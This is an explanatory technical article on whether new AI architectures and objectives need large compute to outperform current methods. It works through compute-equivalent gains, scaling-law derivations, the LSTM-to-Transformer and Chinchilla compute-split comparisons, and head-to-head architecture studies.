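# Whether new AI architectures and training objectives need large amounts of compute to beat current methods

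## What it means to outperform current methods, and what the compute is needed for

AI developers can make better models by training them with more computing power or by changing how they build and train them. Many changes of method look modest or even harmful in a small test, and show their full value, if they have any, only in a large training run. How general this pattern is affects how fast AI could keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing. Part of the disagreement about this arises because people can mean different things when they say that a new method "outperforms" current ones or "needs" a lot of compute.

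### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training runs a large amount of text through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. It grows roughly with the number of parameters active at each step times the number of steps, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses to try out ideas, separate from the final training run.

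A network's architecture determines which computations it applies to its input and in what order. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard choice for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses an operation called attention to relate all the tokens in a passage to one another in parallel, so it can use many processors at once. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, which lets the parameter count grow much faster than the computation per token.

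The training objective, or loss function, is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For most language models, it is the error in predicting the next token. The loss is the value of that quantity, usually on text that the developer held out from training, and lower is better. Researchers can compare a new architecture with an old one by their losses when both use the same objective. A new objective changes what the loss measures, so the old and new losses are not directly comparable, and researchers have to judge the change on a measure common to both models, such as a benchmark score.

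Loss falls as training compute grows, and it falls in a regular enough way that researchers fit formulas to it. A simple scaling law has the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $L$ is the loss. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ sets the height of the curve, and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply the rest of the loss falls. The exponents are small. With $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss and a hundred times removes about 21%.

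### Measuring an improvement in units of compute

Such flat curves make differences in loss hard to interpret. A drop from 3.10 to 3.05 looks negligible but may match the gain from doubling the compute. Researchers therefore often convert an improvement into its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need to match the newer one.

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \quad \text{at equal performance}$$

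A gain of 2 means that the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute. Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 for enhancements that developers apply after the main training. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) apply it to architectures as well in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They estimate a gain of at least 20 for the Transformer, because a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an earlier machine-translation model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23 times as much. They warn that such estimates cannot correct for differences in training data.

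A developer can also use the same gain to train a better model with a fixed amount of compute, one as good as the old method would have produced with more. Researchers call that larger, hypothetical amount the effective compute, which is the gain multiplied by the compute actually used, according to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given performance. In the same newsletter, Epoch AI estimates this progress at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars, and attributes much of it to better data.

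Comparing one training run of the old method with one of the new measures the gain at only one scale. An improvement is scale-invariant if it shifts the line of capability plotted against compute to the left, so that the gain is the same at every scale. It is scale-dependent if it changes the line's slope, so that the gain varies with scale. In the cases that matter most for this debate, the gain grows with scale.

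Two hypothetical methods show why this causes trouble. Method A has a gain of 2 at every size. Method B has a gain of 0.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, meaning it needs twice as much compute as the method it would replace, but its gain doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, reaching 1 at 10²² FLOP, 2 at 10²⁴ and 4 at 10²⁶. The crossover point, above which B beats the old method, is 10²² FLOP. A researcher who has only 10²⁰ FLOP will keep A and reject B, and anyone who then trains with A at 10²⁶ FLOP will get a gain of 2 instead of 4.

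Sanderson and colleagues draw a similar but not identical distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent advances, and they add that low and high compute lie on a continuum, with no universal threshold between them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay on the same work, Josephson (2025) counts an advance as compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" as scale grows. An improvement that helps a little in small models and a lot in large ones would count as compute-independent, although its gain plainly depends on scale. The two definitions will therefore give different totals for how many past advances were of each kind.

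### Two senses of "outperform"

A new method can outperform a current one by reaching a lower loss with the same compute budget, at a stated budget size, or by producing a model better than the best existing one. A student with one graphics card may be able to show the first. The second is much harder because of the compute that has gone into rival models.

Outsiders can only estimate how much that is. Epoch AI's summary, in a copy dated 22 September 2026, lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is more than a year old, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened on 17 September 2025, already cites it. It is also rough, because Epoch AI based its estimates for Grok 4 (246 million hours on Nvidia's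 H100 chips, at a cost of about 490 million dollars) largely on public statements by xAI, which it describes as often vague. Epoch AI labels the compute figures in its database of models as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

The largest training run has probably grown since then. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and one more year at that rate would take the largest run from 5 × 10²⁶ to around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower figure is safer to work with, because the higher one is extrapolated from a trend and not based on any particular model.

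Suppose, then, that a developer has a new method with a compute-equivalent gain of ten at every scale. This would be a rare find. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whom Josephson quotes, describes most such gains as around 1.2, some as around 2, and only the occasional one as around 10. To match a system that the old method produced with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer needs

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10} = 5 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

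and a little more than that to beat it. At the prices in the Grok 4 estimate, the run would cost about 50 million dollars. It would use about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models.

A university group that used the same method with 10²² FLOP would get a model as good as one trained by the old method with 10²³ FLOP. That is a tenfold gain at equal compute, but the model would still fall short of the best existing system by a factor of 5,000 in effective compute, so the ranking of the world's best models would not change. To overtake that system with 10²² FLOP, the group would need a 50,000-fold gain. So even an improvement that gives the same gain at every scale needs large compute to beat the best existing system. The fact that leading models come from very large training runs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that their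 methods work only at scale.

The sum simplifies by treating the best existing system as the old method plus the largest budget, whereas real systems also differ in their data and methods. Grok 4, for example, had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the news outlet Transformer. The best existing system also keeps improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If frontier budgets keep growing fivefold a year, a developer with a tenfold gain but a fixed budget loses that whole advantage in about 17 months, even against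 rivals whose methods do not improve.

Some gains in compute efficiency do not help a developer overtake the best existing models. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. Taken at face value, that is a more than thirtyfold gain in compute efficiency. But distillation copies from a model that already exists, so a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train cannot use it to exceed that model's capabilities.

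### Four amounts of compute

When people say a method "needs a lot of compute", they may mean the compute needed to find the idea, to check that it works, to benefit from it, or to beat the best existing system with it. These amounts can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same method.

Finding an idea may take very little compute. Sanderson and colleagues say researchers may first identify a compute-dependent innovation in small experiments. Epoch AI's newsletter gives two examples from language models: training on human ratings of a model's answers, and training a model to reason at length before it answers. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, and probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. But people had the ideas, or could have had them, at smaller scales.

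Most experiment compute goes to checking. Before committing to an expensive run, a developer wants to know that a change will still help at that size, and small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said, as the newsletter reports, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Relying on such a result wastes the money spent on a large run. The opposite error, as with method B above, is to reject a change after small tests when it would have helped at large scale, so nobody ever does the large run. Checking includes ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component of a method to measure what it contributes.

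Published compute figures usually cover only the final training run, so this spending is easy to overlook. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that its development probably used more compute in total, including experiments, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to a March 2026 newsletter headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs made up a minority of spending on research and development compute at the companies Epoch examined.

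The compute needed to benefit from a method depends on its crossover point. A scale-invariant improvement helps at any compute budget, while a scale-dependent one with a crossover point helps only above that point, and helps more as compute increases. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a variant of the Transformer's attention that uses less memory. Researchers tried it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and it became valuable once models had grown. The example is awkward, though, because Josephson puts the method's compute-equivalent gain at 1, meaning it saves no training compute, and its benefit is in memory, which that measure does not count.

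The compute needed to overtake the best existing system is that system's compute budget divided by the new method's efficiency gain at the size of the new run, as in the calculation above. A tenfold gain in a test at 10²⁰ FLOP does not guarantee any gain at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Writers often conflate these amounts of compute. Josephson writes that the largest advances of the past needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", which covers both finding and checking. The paper he wrote with Sanderson and colleagues is more careful. It classifies an advance by the scale at which its main benefits are "validated and fully realized", regardless of the scale at which it was discovered. But this still combines checking an advance with benefiting from it, and a researcher who can extrapolate reliably from a series of small runs can check an advance with less compute than it takes to benefit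 from it fully.

### Why forecasters care

If AI systems took over AI research, they might improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chip factories and data centres. Some forecasters think this could lead to a software intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve algorithms without any growth in hardware. Josephson says a key crux of that debate is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If the best improvements need a lot of compute before they outperform current methods, algorithmic progress may not be able to speed up this way without more hardware. The same question matters for export controls on chips, which Sanderson and colleagues took as their starting point. A country cut off from new hardware can still benefit from scale-invariant improvements but may miss the others.

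Tom Davidson, who has written at length on how fast such an acceleration could go, disputes the pessimistic reading. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can now afford a frontier-scale run. Josephson replies that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small only compared with a frontier run, and uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives this reply some support. He calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, so a run that was at the frontier in 2023 is now within reach as an experiment.

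But a freeze on hardware would still leave developers with the machines they already have, so they could use any improvement whose crossover point lies below their present largest run. They would lose the extra gain that comes from making runs larger, and they would have to share a fixed stock of chips among all the ideas that automated researchers came up with. How much that would limit them depends heavily on how much compute it takes to test an idea. Machines that can do one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can instead do 100 tests at 5 × 10²⁴, or 50,000 tests at 10²². If researchers can trust the smaller test, the same hardware can sort through 500 times as many ideas.

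## The mathematics of gains that grow with compute

The scaling laws of the old and new methods determine whether the new method's compute-equivalent gain stays the same at every scale. Suppose the old method's loss follows $L = E + A_o C^{-\alpha_o}$ and the new method's follows $L = E + A_n C^{-\alpha_n}$. The irreducible loss $E$ is the same for both because it depends on the text, not the model.

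### Deriving the gain

The two methods reach the same loss when

$$A_o C_o^{-\alpha_o} = A_n C_n^{-\alpha_n}$$

where $C_o$ and $C_n$ are the amounts of compute that the old and new methods use. $E$ appears on both sides and cancels. Solving for $C_n$ and dividing $C_o$ by it gives the gain:

$$G = \frac{C_o}{C_n} = \left(\frac{A_o}{A_n}\right)^{1/\alpha_n} C_o^{\,1-\alpha_o/\alpha_n}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C_o$ is zero and the gain is the constant $(A_o/A_n)^{1/\alpha}$, so the improvement is scale-invariant. With $\alpha = 0.09$, a new method that cuts the reducible loss by 5% at every budget has a gain of about 1.8.

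If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain is a rising power of compute, and it keeps rising for as long as the two formulas hold. Setting $G = 1$ gives the crossover point:

$$C^* = \left(\frac{A_n}{A_o}\right)^{1/(\alpha_n-\alpha_o)}$$

Even a small difference in exponents can matter. If the method it replaces has an exponent of 0.090, the hypothetical method B needs an exponent of only about 0.105 for its gain to double with every hundredfold increase in compute.

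All this assumes that the old method could reach any loss above $E$ with enough compute. If it levels off at a higher loss, no amount of compute will let it match the new method below that level, so the gain there has no finite value.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fits such curves to small LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same text. The rounded fits are $A = 86.2$ and $\alpha = 0.093$ for the Transformer, and $A = 39.7$ and $\alpha = 0.067$ for the LSTM. The Transformer's curve has the larger coefficient but falls more steeply.

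The crossover is at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute at which the fits begin, so the fitted Transformer curve is ahead throughout the tested range. The crossover is very sensitive to the exponents because their difference is in the denominator. Halving that difference without changing the coefficients would square the crossover, to about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A real refit would move it much less, since the coefficients would also change to keep the curves close to the measured losses.

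Putting the fits into the formula for the gain gives

$$G \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4} \times C_o^{\,0.28}$$

At 10¹⁶ FLOP of LSTM compute, the gain is about 7. Every tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. The gain is therefore about 365 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the budget of a notable model in 2023.

But $C_o$ is the LSTM's budget. The same algebra with the Transformer's budget held fixed gives

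$$G = \left(\frac{A_o}{A_n}\right)^{1/\alpha_o} C_n^{\,\alpha_n/\alpha_o-1} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6} \times C_n^{\,0.39}$$

and at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP this is about 3,600.

| Budget held fixed (FLOP) | Gain if this is the LSTM's budget | Gain if this is the Transformer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 93 | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

Both columns come from the same two curves, read at different losses. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would reach a loss of about 3.2, which a Transformer reaches with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching to a Transformer would cut the compute needed for that loss by a factor of 365. A Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would reach a loss of about 2.7, and an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3,600 times as much compute, to match it. The second factor is larger because the gain grows as the loss falls. For a scale-invariant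 improvement the two factors are the same, which may be why people seldom say which budget they are holding fixed.

Quoting the gain at a stated loss avoids the ambiguity. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and a gain of 29 at 2.5. The rounded fits give about 7 and 25 at those losses. Rounding matters because the exponents are so small that a change of 0.0005 in either one can move the figure of 365 by about 30%.

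Their formal definition of the gain holds the older method's budget fixed, but their published totals appear to hold the newer method's budget fixed. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer whose developers split their compute badly between model size and data, and a factor of 3.7 to fixing that split. The product, about 1,300, should therefore be the gain of a well-balanced early Transformer over the LSTM. They also fitted a curve for that Transformer ($A = 74.9$, $\alpha = 0.089$). At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it gives a gain of about 234 if the LSTM's budget is fixed and about 1,400 if the Transformer's is. Rounding can explain the difference between 1,300 and 1,400, but not between 1,300 and 234.

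Holding the Transformer's budget fixed is sensible when asking how much compute an LSTM would need to match the models of 2023, but it raises the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues multiply by a further 2.6 for improvements they treat as scale-invariant and get a total of 3,360. Under their written definition, the total would be around 600. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the study's largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

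### Splitting compute between model size and data

The gain can also grow when the architecture stays the same. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, so a given compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. Two years later a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced Kaplan's error to three causes: his models were small, he left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and he used a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

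To work out what the error cost, Gundlach and colleagues treat the formula that Hoffmann's team fitted as the truth:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Under Kaplan's rule, $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ only as $C^{0.27}$. The model-size term then falls as $C^{-0.248}$, but the data term falls only as $C^{-0.076}$ and soon makes up most of the reducible loss. Under the best split, both terms fall as $C^{-0.154}$.

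At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The best split, according to the formula, is about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The reducible losses are 0.53 and 0.43. Gundlach and colleagues convert such differences into a compute-equivalent gain with a closed formula. A developer who follows Kaplan with a budget of $C$ reaches a reducible loss of

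$$R = 28738\,C^{-0.2482} + 20.34\,C^{-0.0756}$$

With the best split, reaching the same loss takes only $5.4 \times 10^{19} / R^{6.512}$ FLOP. Dividing $C$ by that amount gives the gain:

$$M(C) = \frac{C\,R^{6.512}}{5.4 \times 10^{19}}$$

This gives about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Because the two rules agree near 10¹⁹ FLOP, comparing them there would have given no reason to prefer either. At 10²⁴ FLOP, following Kaplan's rule would have wasted about 94% of the compute.

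Gundlach and colleagues describe this as scale-dependent progress that is "not an exponent shift". That is right for the middle of the range, but at very large budgets the model-size term becomes negligible and the formula approaches

$$M(C) \approx 6.13 \times 10^{-12} \; C^{0.508}$$

The power 0.508 is $1 - 0.0756/0.1535$, as the general formula gives for two methods with those exponents. A bad enough split therefore eventually acts like a worse exponent. They suggest using this approximation from roughly 10²³ FLOP, but that is too early, because the approximation gives 3.0 there and the full formula gives 7.3.

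They calculated the factor of 3.7 in their total by holding the Kaplan-style developer's budget fixed, but calculated the 1,300 by holding the newer method's budget fixed. If they had used the newer method's budget for both, the product would be the same, but the better split would account for a factor of about 7 and the architecture for correspondingly less. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how many developers ever followed Kaplan's rule, so the calculation compares two recipes and may not describe what companies gained.

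### The choice of reference

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, is always 2.

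The 63% comes almost entirely from larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the gain over the LSTM rises as $C_n^{0.39}$, this growth raises the gain by 73% a year without any new invention, and the fit for the early Transformer gives 59%. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, raises the concern that analysts have mistaken this effect of one past invention for a steady flow of new ones.

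The apparent growth in the gain disappears when performance is held fixed. At a reducible loss of 2.5, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 29 in every year. The gain grows only if the comparison moves to lower losses as compute budgets rise, which happens when analysts follow the best models of each year. An estimate of yearly efficiency improvement measured against an old baseline is therefore a poor guide to how much better this year's methods are than last year's.

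The zero in this example assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2, which may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from other researchers' estimates. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the series would show growth against dense Transformers too, but still none against mixture-of-experts Transformers.

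### What sets the exponent

If the data alone determine the exponent, two well-tuned architectures trained on the same text will have equally steep curves, and the gain of one over the other will be constant. Theorists disagree about whether the exponent depends only on the data.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) treats each training example as a point on a surface with $d$ dimensions, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. The model divides this surface into small regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions takes $2^d$ times as many examples or parameters, so the loss falls as a power law with an exponent proportional to $1/d$. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) had already made this argument for model size and put the exponent at about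 $4/d$. An exponent of 0.08, typical of language models as their parameter count grows, would then mean a surface of about 50 dimensions.

Bahri and colleagues tested how data affects the exponent in image classifiers. Adding noise to the images strongly changed the exponent, while merging the categories into broader ones did not, as expected if the exponent depends on the structure of the inputs and not on the task. The prediction of $4/d$ held up well on synthetic data, where they could set $d$, and less clearly on real images.

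Even so, their results allow that architecture could affect the exponent. The exponent rose as they made their networks wider, up to a critical width, and networks that learned their own features scaled noticeably better than networks with random features. Their theory also uses the dimension of the data as the trained network represents them, which a different architecture might change. They suggest using the exponent as a target for automated architecture search.

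Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the exponent from how often a model needs each of its skills. They suppose that a language model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, such as continuing a numbered list, in order of how often they help. If the $k$-th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(s+1)}$, a model that has learned the first $n$ skills still loses an amount proportional to

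$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(s+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-s}}{s}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, $n$, is proportional to the parameter count, $N$, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-s}$, where the data determine the exponent $s$. An architecture that stores each skill in half the space needs half as many parameters to reach any given loss, which is a constant twofold gain.

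Architecture could still affect the exponent if rarer skills take up more space, an extension of the model that Michaud and colleagues do not make. If the $k$-th skill takes up space proportional to $k^{\gamma}$, the exponent falls from $s$ to $s/(1+\gamma)$. An architecture that is especially inefficient at rare skills, perhaps because they involve words far apart in the text, would have a larger $\gamma$ and therefore a shallower curve on the same data.

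The evidence for the basic model on real language is thin. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for a family of small Transformers called Pythia, which implies that skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.08. They grouped tokens by how similarly the model processed them, treated each group as a skill, and found a slope of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction but also with quite different ones. They think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

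Gundlach and colleagues also list 2021 work by their co-author Jonathan Rosenfeld among the accounts that make data the main influence on scaling. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test. It predicts how loss falls as data grow, with no adjustable parameters, from two measured properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context improves prediction. The predictions closely matched the results of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two datasets. Both kinds of model are Transformers, so the match does not show that an LSTM would have the same exponent.

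Other results count against explanations that trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found scaling laws in models trained on random walks over networks of points, even though these data contain no power-law correlations. They point out that power laws might still arise inside the model during training.

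Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive a compute exponent of 1/6 from features that today's large language models share, such as the softmax function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. They think the data and the details of architecture change only the coefficient. If so, a change that lowered the coefficient by 10% would have a gain of $(1/0.9)^6$, or about 1.9, at every scale where the law holds. They present their account as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and they allow that a sufficiently different design might belong to another class with better exponents.

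Some evidence, mostly from outside natural language, suggests that architecture can change the exponent. Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, studied artificial languages with a nested grammar. They predicted and confirmed in experiments that convolutional networks would improve faster with scale than Transformers, because a convolutional network combines neighbouring symbols in the same way as the grammar generates them. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a similar result for neural networks that compute the forces between atoms, where building in the symmetries of the problem changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. In both cases, the designers matched the architecture to the structure of the data, which they knew better than anyone knows the structure of natural language.

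Training choices may also affect the exponent. According to *Effective Frontiers* (2026), the exponent depends jointly on the data and the optimisation process, so pruning the data or reordering the training examples could improve it, but the paper does not test either proposal. The review of scaling laws in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that data preprocessing can change the exponent, and that the power-law form may itself be partly a result of overly constrained fits.

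One way to reconcile much of this is that the data limit the exponent and the architecture determines how close a model gets to that limit. An LSTM would then scale worse than a Transformer because it is badly suited to text, and two architectures that suit text equally well would scale alike. If Transformers are already near the limit, most further changes to them would bring gains that stay constant as compute grows.

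If two architectures, tuned equally carefully, kept different exponents on the same text over a wide range of compute, then data alone could not determine the exponent. The fits for the LSTM and the Transformer are evidence of this kind. Comparisons across separate studies are not reliable evidence, because exponents can differ between studies even for the same architecture. Hoffmann's team measured a compute exponent of 0.154 for Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues, using a different tokenizer and different data, measured 0.093. That difference is more than twice the one between the Transformer and the LSTM. The view that architecture matters would lose much of its support if better tuning of the LSTM removed the difference between its exponent and the Transformer's.

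Liu and Gore's hypothesis would be doubtful if large, well-trained Transformers settled at exponents far from 1/6, or if their exponents changed with the mix of data. The value of 0.093 does not refute it, because they expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models and accept that, earlier in training, exponents can depend on the data. The same caveat applies to the figure of 3,600. If the two architectures' exponents differ at small scale but converge at large scale, the gain would stop growing, and extrapolating from small models would overstate it.

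## Head-to-head scaling experiments on architectures

Scaling exponents from separate studies are hard to compare, so the most useful evidence comes from teams that trained rival architectures on the same data at several sizes. Some found that the scaling curves run parallel, and others found that one is steeper. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they held equal between architectures and how they fitted the curves.

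### LSTMs against Transformers

Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI made an early comparison of LSTMs and Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same web text as their Transformers, with the same 1,024-token context, and plotted loss against the number of parameters. The Transformers outperformed the LSTMs as the models grew.

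The difference depended on a token's position in the passage. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start as well as the Transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the Transformers kept improving through the whole context. This fits the idea that an architecture that handles distant words badly will have a shallower scaling curve, because larger models have to get more of their further gains from those words.

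Kaplan and colleagues compared architectures at equal parameter counts, which can affect the ranking. They also tested a recurrent Transformer, which reuses its parameters. It did slightly better than the standard Transformer at a given parameter count but used more compute per parameter.

A year later, Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared LSTMs and Transformers by compute on speech in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained the networks at Amazon to predict the next stretch of sound in voice commands drawn from 23,000 hours of recordings. The LSTMs and Transformers shared input and output stages and differed only in the middle. By the paper's formula, its Transformers of 2 to 11 layers had about 0.4 million to 65 million parameters in that middle part.

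The fitted compute exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a Transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so the two curves cross. Both levelled off at the same irreducible loss, 0.306, which supports the assumption that it depends on the data, not the model.

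With those exponents, the Transformer's gain grows by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or 2 for every hundredfold increase. The hypothetical method B behaves almost exactly the same way. In the language experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, the corresponding factor is 1.9 per tenfold increase.

Droppo and Elibol describe one learning-rate schedule for all their speech models. If that schedule suited large Transformers better than large LSTMs, it could have produced part of the difference in slope. Still, the two studies that compare slopes by compute found differences in the same direction, on different kinds of data.

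### Studies that found parallel curves

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which predates the Transformer's dominance. Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to measure how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each dataset into subsets spanning two to three orders of magnitude and searched for the best-fitting model size for each subset. Error fell as a power law, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the domain. Within a domain, better architectures and optimisers lowered the error curve without making it steeper.

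Gundlach and colleagues list *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, a 2022 paper on machine translation, with the Baidu study as finding little change in scaling exponents across architectures or optimisers.

These results do not directly contradict the speech result, because Hestness and colleagues measured the scaling exponent for data, not compute. Two architectures could improve at the same rate with more data, but their curves would still diverge when plotted against compute if one needed its model size, and so its compute per example, to grow faster.

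The Baidu study also shows how much an exponent depends on the fitting method. For translation, Hestness and colleagues tested versions of the same architecture on the same text. They first kept the model at a fixed size and fitted a power law plus a constant, which gave exponents of 0.36 for an LSTM with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. When they let the model grow with the data, the exponent was about 0.128.

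Changes within the Transformer family often have small effects at any model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They estimated that 22% more compute makes up for a 1% higher loss, so making up for 3% would take about 1.8 times the compute. Liu and Gore reanalysed the Chinchilla models and found that loss depended even less on shape. Width-to-depth ratios from about 20 to 180 added less than 5% to the reducible loss. Under their one-sixth law, making up the difference would take at most 34% more compute.

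Liu and Gore also fitted Farseer, a family of Transformers that another team designed and trained. The same exponents of one third for model size, one third for data and one sixth for compute described both families well. This is consistent with their hypothesis that such design details change only the coefficients, but it is weak evidence about architectures that differ more.

### Ten architectures trained with one recipe

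*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison. The team, at Google and DeepMind, trained more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, covering what they counted as ten architectures. They trained every model on the same text for 524,288 steps, with the same vocabulary and optimiser. They then fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks, so the study has both pretraining losses and task scores.

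The main claim of "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" is that the best architecture changes with scale. The paper also reports that the plain Transformer scaled best, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. It measures scaling by the slope of a straight line fitted to each architecture's loss against the logarithm of its compute. The plain Transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, followed by the Universal Transformer, which reuses its layers, at 0.50. The Performer, which replaces standard attention with an approximation that takes less compute, had a slope of only 0.25.

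These slopes are a poor guide to whether a gain grows with compute. In a line refitted to the plain Transformer's five main results, loss falls by 0.54 per tenfold increase in compute, but the drop is about 0.93 per tenfold between the two smallest models and only 0.29 between the third and fourth. An architecture that is 1.3 times as efficient at every budget is further along this flattening curve, so its fitted line will be less steep even though its gain is constant. Conversely, the Universal Transformer has the second-steepest line, yet it needed about 2.5 times as much compute as the plain Transformer to reach the same loss at its second size, and 3.5 times at its third.

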